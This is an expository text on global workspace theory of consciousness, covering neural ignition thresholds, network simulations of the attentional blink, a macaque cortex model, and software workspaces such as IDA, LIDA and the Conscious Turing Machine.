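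The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has many modules working in parallel, but they lack the rich connections with one another that cortical areas have. Damage to it can ruin fine control of movement without directly impairing what a person is conscious of. Having many modules is therefore not enough to make a workspace; they must also be able to influence each other widely.

### How different modules can use one message

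Modules represent things differently. A visual area may represent a position through the activity of neurons at the matching point on a map of the visual field, while a motor area represents an arm movement. If a broadcast is a single message, all the modules seem to need a common code to use it.

Shanahan thinks this problem comes from picturing modules as little people who speak and listen. A signal is only a pattern in space and time, with no meaning in itself, and it matters because of how it changes the receiving module's activity. To inform two others, a module must be able to send each of them a range of signals, and each must respond differently to different ones. The two receivers don't have to get the same signal. The auditory area can affect the neck muscles through one pattern of firing and memory through another.

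This removes the need for a common code, but it makes the broadcast look more like many private messages sent at once. It still differs from private messages because all the signals depend on the same state at the same time, and because they reach modules with no special connection to the subject. Each receiver must also have evolved or learned to respond suitably, which is easier to understand for the sound of breaking glass than for an idea nobody has had before. The layout of the cortex may help a little. Many areas preserve the spatial arrangement of the senses, so neighbouring points in view activate neighbouring neurons in one map after another. This gives these areas a partial common code for location, but not for the meaning of a word.

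### Thinking in steps

The experiments with masked digits suggested that one module's result reaches the next only through the workspace. *The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposed a way for the workspace to link such steps into a longer calculation. It combined the GNW with production systems, which psychologists had used to model reasoning. A production is a rule with a condition and an action. Many productions test their conditions against memory at the same time, but only one acts. Its action changes the contents of memory, which satisfies the conditions of other productions, and the cycle begins again. Alan Turing's imaginary computing machine of 1936 similarly read and rewrote symbols on a tape. In the 2011 proposal, working memory takes the place of the tape.

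On this account, each production corresponds to a group of neurons in the brain. A group fires faster as sensory and memory neurons supply evidence that its production's condition holds, and the groups inhibit one another. The first group to reach its threshold ignites and broadcasts. It can then trigger a movement, rewrite working memory, revive a fading memory trace or activate a specialised module. Each step takes 100 to 250 milliseconds. Rewards strengthen the connections that led to useful productions. Random activity occasionally lets an unusual production win, so the system may discover a better one.

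Zylberberg and colleagues illustrate this with visual tasks, but multiplying 12 by 13 in one's head shows it more simply.

| Step | In working memory | Winning production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 13 | If both factors have two digits, split one into tens and units | 12 × 10 and 12 × 3 |
| 2 | 12 × 10 and 12 × 3 | If a factor is 10, write a zero after the other | 120 and 12 × 3 |
| 3 | 120 and 12 × 3 | If a familiar product remains, recall it | 120 and 36 |
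| 4 | 120 and 36 | If only partial products remain, add them | 156 |
| 5 | 156 | If the answer is ready, say it | The person says "156" |

Each step has losing productions too. The digits in the first row also give some support to adding 12 and 13, but working memory also holds the goal of multiplying, which favours the other production. In the second row, two productions meet their conditions, and either could be selected. The order of the steps follows from what working memory contains at each point, without a supervisor. The person can report the sequence 120, 36, 156 but not how the 36 came to mind, because the search for it ran in parallel inside a module. If the 120 fades before the fourth step, the person has to work it out again. The five steps would take between 0.5 and 1.25 seconds. Many people would need longer, probably because a step such as 120 + 36 breaks down into smaller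 ones.

The best evidence for a serial stage comes from experiments in which people do two quick tasks at once. Even when the tasks use different senses and body parts, the second response comes late if the first task is still in progress, and people do not notice the delay. Recordings also show separate steps in monkeys that had to trace a curve to a coloured marker and then find a disc of the same colour. Neurons in visual area V1 responded to the display after 41 milliseconds. Their response to the traced curve had strengthened by 192 milliseconds, and their response to the disc began to strengthen at 435. The 243-millisecond gap between the two is within the range predicted for one step, but the recordings do not show that a broadcast connected the two operations.

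Zylberberg and colleagues treat strict seriality as an approximation, because a losing operation can still make some progress in the background. They had simulated only two independent tasks in detail, not a chain in which one result feeds the next. They also leave open how neurons could represent a variable. Without variables, the brain would need a separate rule for each pair of numbers it multiplies, such as one for splitting the 13 in 12 × 13.

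### Whether broadcast causes consciousness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001) that consciousness consists in a content being widely available. On his view, it is a mistake to read workspace theory as saying that broadcasting a content then causes it to become conscious, though that reading is natural.

Dennett compared consciousness to fame. In his story, Jim has written a remarkable first novel and is due to appear on a magazine cover and on television. The day before he would have become famous, an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month people pay attention to nothing else. Jim had everything that normally leads to fame, but he was not famous. Fame consists in people talking about someone and recognising them in the street, and is not a separate property that causes them to do so. In the same way, Dennett thinks, a content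 is conscious because of its effects on memory, speech and action, so nothing can be conscious for a few milliseconds without having any of those effects.

Fame requires other people who are conscious, so the comparison could imply, again, that the brain contains conscious spectators. Dennett saw this problem and suggested "clout", or political influence, as a better word, because parts of the brain can differ in influence without knowing about each other. He was willing to call these parts homunculi, or little people, provided that each was more stupid than the person they make up, and that the simplest were stupid enough for a machine to replace them.

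No masking experiment could decide between the two views, because both predict that people will be conscious of whatever is broadcast. Dennett is right about conscious access almost by definition, because once a broadcast has made a content available, it has no further event of access to cause. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness. *The Global Workspace*, a post on a philosophy blog, concedes that the experiments establish only what accompanies phenomenal consciousness, not what it is. It adds that anyone with principled reasons to reject non-physical qualities of experience may identify phenomenal consciousness with the broadcast by default. That inference is reasonable, but those reasons have to come from philosophy. Block could also accept that experience is physical and still identify it with activity in the visual areas before any broadcast. Dennett asks in reply what would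 make such activity an experience if the person cannot know about it. This challenges Block's view but does not show that it is false.

Dennett's version also differs from the GNW in requiring that a content actually have influence. Dehaene and Naccache speak of availability, which a content can have even if nothing uses it. Shanahan raises a difficulty for availability with the example of a visitor who looks at a patch of red in a painting. It could remind her of a traffic light or make her turn away, but most of these possible responses never occur, and it is hard to see what she would lose if the modules that would produce them were missing. The reader might likewise hear the glass break, do nothing, and forget it a second later. The sound was available, so it was conscious by Dehaene and Naccache's wording, but on Dennett's account it had very little of the influence that consciousness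 consists in. An experimenter cannot easily settle the matter by asking the reader about the sound, because answering gives the sound an influence it would not otherwise have had.

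## The threshold: how a state ignites the workspace

On the GNW account, a masked digit that a person sees on only some trials becomes conscious on the trials in which the neural activity it evokes passes a threshold. In models of the GNW, this threshold comes from feedback, in which active neurons excite other neurons that excite them in return. The models have no gatekeeper that compares the candidates and admits the strongest. A gatekeeper would need access to the results of every module before it could compare them, and the workspace is supposed to provide that access.

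### A threshold in one equation

A single equation can show how this works. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to a brain. Let *r* be the activity of the neurons that support one content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *I* be the input they receive:

dr/dt = −r + 1/(1 + exp(−(r + I − 0.65)/0.1))

The left side is the rate at which activity changes. On the right, −r makes activity fade when nothing sustains it. One unit of time is the time constant, the time unsupported activity takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. The fraction is the drive, which pushes activity up. It rises along a steep S-shaped curve as r + I increases, reaching half its maximum when r + I is 0.65. Because r appears inside the drive, activity helps to sustain itself.

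Activity stays constant when the drive equals r. With no input, this happens at three values of r, about 0.0015, 0.77 and 0.955. The lowest is rest and the highest is the ignited state. Both are stable, so the system is bistable. The middle value is the threshold between them. If activity starts at 0.7, the drive is only 0.62, so activity falls, which weakens the drive further, and the system ends at rest. If activity starts at 0.8, the drive is 0.82, and ignition follows, in which activity amplifies itself until it reaches 0.955, without a stimulus.

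Now suppose that a lasting input grows slowly from zero. At first r rises only slightly, to about 0.11. When the input passes about 0.33, the resting state disappears and r jumps to nearly 1. If the input then returns to zero, r stays high, because the ignited state is stable without input. Ignition ends only when inhibition pushes the input below about −0.03. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At an input of 0.2, for example, the system may be at rest or ignited, depending on its past.

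A brief pulse must carry r past the point of no return before it stops. Solving the equation for pulses of different strengths gives these results:

| Pulse | Constant background | How long the pulse must last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | No duration is enough |
| 0.4 | None | About 4.0 time constants |
| 0.6 | None | About 1.7 time constants |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | About 3.3 time constants |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | No duration is enough |

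The pulse of 0.3 fails because activity levels off near 0.045, however long the pulse lasts. Under the pulse of 0.4, activity reaches 0.07 after one time constant, 0.17 after two, 0.44 after three and 0.78 after four. If that pulse stops after three time constants, activity falls back to rest, even though it had risen far above its starting level.

The fourth row shows how activity elsewhere in the network can help a weak stimulus. A background of 0.1 cannot ignite the system by itself, but it raises the total input during the pulse to 0.4. Because it continues after the pulse, it also lowers the point of no return from 0.77 to 0.58, so this pulse can be shorter than a pulse of 0.4 without a background. If the background varied from moment to moment between 0 and 0.1, the same pulse would ignite the system on some trials and not on others. In the last row the background is inhibitory, as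 it might be if a rival content were active, and it prevents ignition by a pulse that would otherwise have ignited the system quickly.

Neither 0.33 nor 0.77 appears in the equation. The drive has its own soft threshold at 0.65, much as a real neuron fires only above a certain voltage. Without feedback, that would produce only a graded response, with activity rising and falling with the input. Multiplying the r inside the drive by any number below 0.4 removes the jump at every level of input. Multiplying it by 0.95 is enough to remove the ignited state at zero input. The ignition threshold therefore depends on the strength of the whole loop, and no single component contains it.

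### Simulated neurons and the attentional blink

In *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data*, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux (2003) built a threshold of this kind out of simulated neurons and used it to explain the attentional blink. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) used the same general architecture to study activity that arises without a stimulus.

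The later network has four areas, A to D, in ascending order, and the stimulus arrives at A. Each area contains two columns of 120 neurons, one for each of two possible stimuli, for a total of 960 neurons. A simulated neuron adds up the currents that reach it, fires a spike when its voltage exceeds a limit, and then cannot fire again for 4 milliseconds.

Signals between areas travel upwards through AMPA receptors, whose current fades with a time constant of 2.4 milliseconds, and downwards through NMDA receptors, whose time constant is 40 milliseconds. Both are receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the cortex. The upward path is therefore fast and brief, while the downward path is slow enough to keep activity going after a stimulus has ended. Each area sends feedback to all the areas below it, and this feedback is twice as strong between columns that represent the same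 stimulus. Within an area, each column's inhibitory connections to its rival are five times as strong as those to itself.

When Dehaene and Changeux stimulated a single column on its own, its extra activity ended almost as soon as the stimulus did. In the full network, a very brief stimulus sent a short wave of firing up through the areas, and then the network fell quiet. But a stimulus longer than a critical duration activated the higher areas strongly enough for their feedback to reactivate the lower ones, which excited the higher ones again. All four areas then fired together for 200 to 300 milliseconds. Neurons in area A showed two peaks of activity, one from the first upward wave and one from the returning feedback. Switching off the downward connections removed only the second peak. Weaker connections raised the threshold, and below a certain strength no stimulus could ignite the network.

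This gives a mechanism for the blink. While the columns for the first target are ignited, they inhibit the columns for the second. The second target still produces its upward wave, but not the reverberation that would follow if the network were free. This fits the blink recordings, in which missed and seen words evoked almost the same early response. The model explains less about why the workspace is so small. Its strong inhibition between two columns builds in a limit of one content at a time, so the simulation cannot show why people can hold about four unrelated items.

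The two columns "compete" only in the sense that activity in one reduces activity in the other. Neither represents the contest or adjusts its behaviour to win. This competition is therefore no reason to call a column an agent, although real modules may do more than these columns.

In the single equation, only inhibition from outside could end ignition. The simulated neurons also have adaptation, which makes each of them harder to fire after a run of spikes. Adaptation builds up during ignition until feedback can no longer sustain the firing. When Dehaene and Changeux removed it, the activity lasted more or less for ever. Baars and his colleagues had suggested that a content leaves the workspace when the receiving modules stop supporting it, but in this network adaptation is enough to end ignition.

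Because adaptation sets the duration, a brief stimulus and a somewhat longer one produce ignited states of the same length. In one set of simulations, every stimulus that crossed the threshold and lasted less than 230 milliseconds produced about 230 milliseconds of activity. Longer stimuli produced activity that lasted about as long as the stimulus. Dehaane and Changeux compared this with a 1970 experiment by Robert Efron, in which subjects judged all flashes below a critical length to last equally long, about 130 milliseconds. The simulations reproduced this pattern but with a longer minimum duration. That difference matters little because the strength of adaptation was a free choice, but for the same reason the matching pattern is only weak support for the model.

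### The same stimulus, two outcomes

To see what happens near the threshold, Dehaene and Changeux ran 100 trials with the same 15-millisecond stimulus. The first peak appeared on most trials. The second was either strong and prolonged or absent, with few cases in between. In area A, the average activity on the two kinds of trial was nearly the same until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged sharply.

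The difference came from activity already under way when the stimulus arrived. Even at rest, the simulated neurons produced oscillations of roughly 40 cycles per second, which grew and shrank irregularly. Ignition was more likely when the first spikes reached area A while its neurons were already close to firing. This is the background effect in the fourth row of the table above. Of the several features of earlier activity tested, only the timing of the oscillation was a statistically significant predictor of the outcome, with a p-value just below 0.045. With that many features tested, the result could be due to chance, and more simulated trials would have settled the question with little extra computing.

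The simulations produced oscillations in two ways. In some, each neuron had currents that made it oscillate by itself. In others, the neurons fired only at random, and the loops between thalamus and cortex turned this noise into a rhythm because a signal took about 25 milliseconds to travel round a loop. Ignition worked much the same way in both cases.

### How spontaneous activity moves the threshold

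Vigilance also influences the threshold. Dehaene and Changeux represented all the arousing signals from the brain stem and nearby structures as a single current that reaches every neuron. By their convention, a more negative number means more arousal.

| Arousing current (μA/cm²) | What the network does |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | Ignites only for stimuli longer than 30 ms, and is otherwise silent |
| −0.8 | Ignites for stimuli of about 15 ms |
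| −1.0 | Ignites for stimuli as short as 5 ms |
| Beyond −1.2 | Ignites repeatedly without any stimulus |

With less current than in the first row, even a long, intense stimulus activates only the thalamus and the lowest area. Dehaene and Changeux compared this with sleep and the vegetative state, in which sounds still activate the auditory cortex but not the wide network that responds in a waking person. They tentatively compared the first row, where the network is silent but can still ignite, with the minimally conscious state, in which patients show fluctuating signs of perception.

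In the model, the oscillations begin at a definite point as arousal increases, but their size grows smoothly from zero, so wakefulness can vary by degrees. Ignition, the model's other transition, is a jump in which several measures of activity, including firing rates and synchrony, rise together to a new level. A content could therefore be halfway into the workspace only for a moment.

At high arousal, the network also ignites without a stimulus. Neurons for one of the contents begin to fire together at up to 100 spikes per second, and the neurons for the other contents fall silent. A stimulus ignites the network from the bottom up, whereas spontaneous ignition almost always starts in area D and spreads down. If the network has more than two contents, it switches abruptly between them in random order. Dehaene and Changeux likened this to William James's stream of thought.

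They then tested how spontaneous ignition affects the response to a stimulus. Their simulation was deterministic, so restarting it from the same state reproduced the same activity exactly. They found a moment when the first content ignited spontaneously, then reran the simulation, adding a stimulus for the second content at various times. The stimulus ignited the network normally if it arrived well before or after the spontaneous ignition, but produced only a brief upward wave if it arrived during it. A stimulus that arrived just before the spontaneous ignition prevented it.

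Spontaneous activity can therefore either help or hinder a stimulus's access to the workspace. Moderate activity lowers the threshold by bringing neurons closer to firing. Spontaneous activity that has fully ignited inhibits the stimulus and can block it altogether, as in the last row of the table of pulses. Dehaene and Changeux proposed that this blocking explains inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something in plain view. They suggested that an unrelated train of thought could block perception in the same way.

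A spontaneous ignition lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds, but people can miss an object for 700 milliseconds. Blocking the object for that long would take a series of ignitions, close enough together that the object could not take over between them. A demanding task might produce such a series by repeatedly supporting its own contents, but the simulation contains no task and no mechanism that would favour relevant contents over irrelevant ones.

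Dehaene and Changeux concluded that spontaneous activity gives the organism some autonomy from its surroundings, since it can generate internal states without input and maintain them despite distractions. They credited this autonomy to the whole organism, not to its columns or areas. The autonomy is also limited, because independence from the current input is at most one part of being an agent. Their simulated network has no goals, and they left out the systems that evaluate rewards.

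### A model of the macaque cortex

The 2003 model, with its four areas in a neat order, is much simpler than a brain. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, including Dehaene and Claire Sergent, who had built the 2003 model, tested whether ignition would still occur with the measured wiring of a monkey's cortex. Their model has 40 areas, whose connections researchers had measured by injecting a tracer into one area and counting the labelled cells in the others. Each simulated area has two groups of excitatory neurons and one group of inhibitory ones, and the model tracks each group's average firing rate instead of individual spikes.

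The model's equation for a group of synapses has the same basic form as the illustration above:

ds/dt = −s/τ + γ(1 − s)f

Here s is the fraction of receptor channels that are open, f is the firing rate of the sending neurons, and γ is a constant. In the first term, channels close at a rate set by the time constant τ, which is 60 milliseconds for NMDA receptors and 2 milliseconds for AMPA receptors. In the second, they open, and the factor (1 − s) keeps the fraction from exceeding 1. Open channels make the receiving neurons fire faster, and where those neurons excite each other, their firing opens more channels.

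Klatzmann and colleagues gave the visual area V1 a weak input for 50 milliseconds. V1 responded in proportion to the strength of the input and soon returned to its baseline. Area 9/46d, in the prefrontal cortex, ended each trial either firing at about 40 spikes per second or nearly silent. The researchers counted a trial as a detection if this area ended above 15 spikes per second. A stronger input made detection more likely but did not raise the level that the prefrontal area reached. When they compared detections with misses, the stimulus and the network were identical, and only random noise differed.

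To find out why, they reduced the model to one area with one excitatory and one inhibitory group. Without a stimulus, this model has a low stable state with s near 0, a high stable state near 0.5, and an unstable point near 0.2. A stimulus temporarily removes the low state and the unstable point, so activity starts to climb towards the high state at a speed that varies with the noise. When the stimulus stops, both points return, and activity falls back unless it has passed 0.2, in which case it keeps climbing. They call this a dynamic bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's states. In the single equation, a pulse of 0.4 likewise removes the resting state, and activity climbs until the pulse ends.

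The anatomy also helps explain where ignition happens. Klatzmann and colleagues adjusted the model so that area 9/46d would be bistable, but about 17 areas, mostly in the frontal and parietal cortex, had two states. These are roughly the regions where the GNW places its workspace neurons. The wiring therefore helped determine which areas had two states, though less than it might seem, because the extra current that stood for vigilance went only to the top three-quarters of the hierarchy of areas.

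The threshold also need not belong to any one area. Klatzmann's group had adapted a model of working memory from *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* (Mejías and Wang, 2022), in which loops between areas could sustain activity even when no area could do so in isolation. If ignition works like this, a coalition of areas enters the workspace because of the connections between them, and none of them could have entered alone. Anyone who describes the competitors as agents would then have to say whether the agent is the module or the temporary coalition.

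### Which connections ignition needs

Tracing studies show which areas are connected, but not which receptors carry the signals or whether the signals reach excitatory or inhibitory cells. Klatzmann and colleagues therefore tried many combinations of receptors and target cells in their model. In some versions, activity always returned to baseline. In others, the whole cortex stayed active, including V1. In the rest, the association areas ignited while the sensory areas responded briefly, as in recordings from monkeys.

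The realistic versions needed upward signals that reached mainly excitatory cells through fast AMPA receptors, and downward signals that reached both excitatory and inhibitory cells with a larger share of NMDA receptors. The 2005 network had a similar but sharper division, with only NMDA receptors on its downward connections. When Klatzmann's group stimulated a parietal area and measured its effect on the visual area V2, the peak AMPA current was more than five times the peak NMDA current, even though this was a downward connection.

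NMDA receptors mattered most in the connections within each area. When they carried 20 per cent of the local excitation, the active areas averaged an implausible 173 spikes per second. At 80 per cent, the average was 40. When they carried all the local excitation, bistability disappeared, apparently because some fast excitation is needed to start the slow NMDA excitation.

The realistic versions implied that NMDA receptors' share of the combined NMDA and AMPA receptors should fall from the sensory areas to the association areas, and the unrealistic versions implied the reverse. Klatzmann and colleagues checked this in 109 regions of the macaque cortex with autoradiography, which uses radioactive substances to measure receptors in slices of brain. The share fell as regions rose in the hierarchy, with a correlation of −0.81. The model still ignited when they put in the measured values.

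This is better evidence than a model reproducing what it was designed to do, because the original search did not use the receptor measurements. However, the model did not predict the data in advance, since the same circle of researchers had published the measurements in 2023 and earlier anatomical studies in humans had already found a decline of this kind. A harder test would be to measure the share of NMDA receptors in each type of connection, which nobody has yet done. The model implies that this share is lowest in upward connections, higher in downward ones and highest within an area.

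The larger model also differs from the older one in how the sensory areas behave. In the 2005 network, ignition spreads all the way down, most visibly as the second peak in area A. In Klatzmann's model, feedback tends to inhibit the lower areas, and V1 plays no part in the lasting activity. Recordings from real visual areas are inconsistent, with late activity in some studies and little or none in others. Klatzmann and colleagues suggest that many tasks do not require the fine detail that early visual areas represent. That is plausible, but so far it only explains results that were already known.

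The models also differ in how ignition ends. In the macaque model, the prefrontal activity continues until the trial ends or the experimenter removes the vigilance current. This is more like holding something in working memory than like a single, brief broadcast. A complete model would need to account for both how people can hold one content for seconds and how one content quickly gives way to the next.

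Other large models suggest what is missing from a simulated cortex with a single vigilance current. In *A dopamine gradient controls access to distributed working memory*, Froudist-Walsh, Bliss and colleagues (2021) found that their simulated macaque cortex held information best at an intermediate level of dopamine. In *The non-specific matrix thalamus facilitates the cortical information processing modes*, Müller, Munn and colleagues (2023) added the matrix thalamus, a part of the thalamus with widespread connections to the cortex. In their model, the matrix thalamus changed which patterns of cortical activity were stable, and stimulating it countered the effects of the anaesthetic propofol, as stimulation had done in macaques. The threshold may therefore depend partly on structures that hold none of the competing contents.

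### What the models assume and what they predict

All these models assume that ignition is conscious access, but nothing in their equations requires this. Klatzmann and colleagues accept that if the GNW were wrong, their model could still explain why activity jumps across the cortex, but the jump would no longer explain access.

They also assume connections strong enough for two stable states. In the search through different versions of the macaque model, realistic wiring allowed a threshold but did not guarantee one. The simulations are therefore evidence that a brain could select contents this way. Only experiments can show that it does, and a later section covers those done in people and monkeys.

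The models make testable predictions. Early activity in sensory areas should increase gradually with stimulus strength, whether or not the person notices the stimulus. Trials should fall into two separate groups, with high or low late activity in association areas, even when the stimulus is always the same. In the macaque model, the two groups separate after about 100 milliseconds, which is close to the timing in recordings from monkeys. In people listening for faint sounds, the split comes later, at about 250 milliseconds.

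The 2005 model also predicts what should move the threshold. Sleep deprivation should raise it, and drugs that act on the arousal systems, such as nicotine, might lower it. People with schizophrenia process masked images unconsciously just as well as other people do, but need more favourable conditions to see them. Dehaene and Changeux attributed this to weak feedback from the prefrontal and cingulate cortex and predicted that nicotine would partly restore the normal threshold. The more strongly a distracting thought activates the workspace before a stimulus arrives, the more completely it should block that stimulus.

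The most direct test would be to interrupt the feedback by cooling the distant association areas while recording from the visual cortex. This should shrink the second peak but not the first. Dehaene and Changeux added that the brain has many feedback loops, so disabling a few might only raise the threshold. That is anatomically reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to refute, because a surviving second peak could mean that some loop was still working. The macaque model predicts no second peak in V1, so recordings there could count against one model or the other. They would not decide whether the GNW is right, since both models are versions of it.

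## Other rules of entry, in workspaces written as software

In models of the GNW, a content enters the workspace when its activity crosses a threshold that feedback creates. Designers who write a workspace as software can choose any rule of entry, and several have chosen a different one. Their programs help separate what any workspace needs from what may be particular to the brain.

### Threshold, winner-take-all and lottery

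Suppose three modules submit reports at the same moment, one of a sound, one of an itch and one of a memory. Each report has a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed threshold admits every report above a set strength, here 0.5. Winner-take-all admits only the strongest report, however weak. A weighted lottery draws one report at random, and each report's chance is its strength divided by the total strength of the reports.

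| Rule | Sound 0.20, itch 0.25, memory 0.28 | Sound 0.55, itch 0.60, memory 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | Nothing enters | All three enter |
| Winner-take-all | The memory enters | The memory enters |
| Weighted lottery | Sound 27%, itch 34%, memory 38% | Sound 28%, itch 31%, memory 41% |

Only the threshold rule can leave the workspace empty, which happens when no content reaches the threshold. It can also admit more than one content at once, so a workspace with room for only one needs a further rule. In the network that Dehaene and Changeux simulated in 2005, inhibition between the columns served as that rule. The GNW therefore combines a threshold with a form of winner-take-all.

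The rules also give different results as one report gets stronger. If its rivals have a total strength of 0.5, its chance of winning a lottery rises smoothly, from 17 per cent at a strength of 0.1 to 29 per cent at 0.2, 44 per cent at 0.4 and 62 per cent at 0.8. With a fixed threshold and little noise, the chance jumps from almost zero to almost 100 per cent at one strength. Winner-take-all also produces a jump, but at the strength of the strongest rival, so the jump moves when the competition changes.

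Under any rule of entry, a report either enters the workspace or stays out on a given occasion. So if people either see a stimulus or miss it, with nothing in between, that alone does not show that the brain uses a threshold.

### Demons and codelets

Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium of 1959, a design for a program that recognises patterns such as printed letters, uses winner-take-all. Selfridge called its modules demons. Some detect simple features, such as a horizontal bar. Each letter also has a demon, which multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and "shrieks" in proportion to the total. A decision demon then picks the loudest, even if all the shrieks are faint.

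The program learns by changing the weights slightly and keeping the changes that improve its results. It also discards feature demons that have little influence and makes new ones by altering or combining the useful ones. So a demon is only a small calculation, and a procedure outside it makes the improvements. Pandemonium has competition but no workspace, because the decision demon sends nothing back to the others.

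Stan Franklin, a computer scientist who worked with Baars, built programs that did have a broadcast. His group at the University of Memphis wrote IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent) to find new postings for US Navy sailors, a job that human staff did by negotiating with each sailor. IDA exchanged emails with the sailors, searched the Navy's databases and checked possible postings against the Navy's rules.

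IDA's modules are codelets, short pieces of code that each do one small job and run independently. An attention codelet watches for one kind of situation, such as a sailor's request for a particular port. When it finds one, it forms a coalition with the codelets that carry the relevant information. The program then broadcasts the coalition whose members have the highest average activation, so adding a weakly active codelet to a coalition can make it less likely to be broadcast. Two codelets with activations of 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, but adding a third with an activation of 0.2 lowers the average to 0.6. In the GNW's simulated networks, by contrast, extra neurons that excite the others help a content to ignite.

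When an attention codelet gets a proposed posting broadcast, IDA starts a timer before acting on it. Other codelets can object or propose a different posting, but only by winning a broadcast themselves. If the time runs out without an objection, IDA offers the sailor the posting. Franklin took this procedure from William James, who thought that an idea of an action leads to the action unless another idea opposes it.

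LIDA, which Franklin's group developed from IDA by adding several kinds of learning, separates the question of what enters from the question of when. In the version that Javier Snaider, Ryan McCall and Franklin described in 2011, any of four events can trigger a broadcast:

- one coalition's activation exceeds a threshold;
- the total activation of all the coalitions exceeds a threshold;
- no new coalition has arrived for a set time;
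- no broadcast has occurred for a set time.

Whichever event comes first, the coalition with the highest activation enters. A threshold in LIDA lets strong contents in sooner but does not permanently exclude weak ones. If each of the three weak reports is treated as a coalition, none reaches 0.5, but their total is 0.73. A threshold of 0.7 on the total would therefore trigger a broadcast of the strongest, the memory. If the threshold on the total were 1, the memory would still enter when one of the timers ran out.

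### The Conscious Turing Machine

*A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a workspace whose contents are chosen by a weighted lottery. Its Conscious Turing Machine is a mathematical definition, not a working program. The machine has more than ten million processors, which are its modules, and a short-term memory with room for one item, which is its workspace. At each tick of a clock, about ten times a second, every processor submits a "chunk". Some time later, one of these chunks, picked by the lottery, reaches the short-term memory and goes out to all the processors.

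A chunk contains its processor's address, the time, a short message called the gist, and three numbers called the weight, intensity and mood. The processor sets the weight, which is positive for good news and negative for bad. The intensity starts as the absolute value of the weight, and the mood starts equal to the weight.

The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. If two chunks have intensities *a* and *b*, the chunk with intensity *a* wins with probability

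a/(a + b)

If both are zero, each has an even chance. The winner moves up with its gist and weight unchanged, but its new intensity is the sum of both intensities, and its new mood is the sum of both moods.

This addition makes the tournament fair. Suppose that the sound (0.20) meets the itch (0.25), while the memory (0.28) meets a chunk with an intensity of zero and is certain to win. The sound has a 0.20/0.45, or 44 per cent, chance of winning its match. If it wins, it enters the final with the combined intensity of 0.45 and has a 0.45/0.73, or 62 per cent, chance of winning there. Its overall chance is 27 per cent, as in the table. If winners kept only their own intensities, the memory's easy first match would raise its chance from 38 to 55 per cent.

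Blum and Blum have a theorem that covers the general case. Let *f* be the function that measures a chunk's strength in the competition. If *f* is additive, so that the winner of each match carries forward the sum of both values, then

P(a chunk enters) = f(that chunk) ÷ (sum of f over all the chunks)

A processor's place in the tournament then makes no difference. Intensity is additive, but the size of the mood is not, because good and bad news can cancel out. Blum and Blum give the example of someone who spots a ten-dollar bill just as another person picks it up. If the pleasure has a weight of +100 and the disappointment −100, the winner of their match goes forward with a mood of zero and loses to chunks with weights as small as 1 and 2, so the person would be conscious of neither feeling.

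Every processor submits a chunk at every tick and one chunk always wins, so the machine has no threshold and its workspace is never empty after the first competition. The drawback, which threshold and winner-take-all systems avoid, is that many negligible chunks can together outweigh an important one. If an alarm has an intensity of 1,000 and ten million other chunks have 0.001 each, the others total 10,000 and the alarm wins only about 9 per cent of the draws. At ten draws a second, it would still win about once a second. But the machine works well only if processors with nothing to report set their weights very close to zero.

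The machine is also slow. A tournament among ten million chunks has about 23 rounds, so at a tenth of a second per round, a chunk takes about 2.3 seconds to reach the short-term memory. Blum and Blum point out that people seem to take about this long to become aware of decisions they made unconsciously. But it is much too long for perception, because in the attentional blink, brain responses to seen and missed words differ within 300 milliseconds. With ten chunks in each match instead of two, the delay falls to 0.7 seconds.

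Each processor learns how to set its weights by running a "sleeping experts" algorithm. If its chunk fails to enter the workspace but the algorithm rates the information as more valuable than what did enter, the algorithm raises the intensity of the processor's future chunks. If its chunk enters but turns out to be less valuable than one that failed, the algorithm lowers that intensity. Unlike the columns in the 2005 network, these processors adjust to winning and losing, but the algorithm favours valuable information rather than winning as such.

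Processors can also stop using the workspace. If one repeatedly broadcasts a question and another's answer proves useful, a direct link forms between them, and their later exchanges are unconscious. This rule formalizes Baars's account of learning to ride a bicycle. After a broadcast, processors can sustain its content by exchanging chunks over these links, and Blum and Blum relate this exchange to ignition. The part of their machine that most resembles ignition therefore comes after entry and does not determine what enters. They acknowledge that ignition in the GNW is considerably more complicated.

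### Modules built from language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots run on such models. Two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, asked what a program built around one would need in order to have a workspace. They argued that earlier systems such as IDA were hard to judge because their designers had not set out exact conditions. They proposed four:

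1. The system contains modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into the workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the result.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, and makes them more coherent.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

They present these as the conditions for phenomenal consciousness if workspace theory is true, and they leave out ignition, a sudden, nonlinear rise in activity. They choose the conditions by asking what a workspace is useful for. Their answer is that it sorts important information from unimportant, keeps it consistent, coordinates the modules and helps to correct errors, and they see no reason why any of this should require ignition. This is a good argument about usefulness, since LIDA does much of this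 without ignition. But it cannot show that ignition is irrelevant to experience. They assume that it is when they define consciousness by its high-level functions.

They also leave out a limit on the workspace's size. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious, and of more things. The theory's usual explanation for why conscious contents compete is limited capacity, but in their version the bottleneck at the entrance can explain the competition instead.

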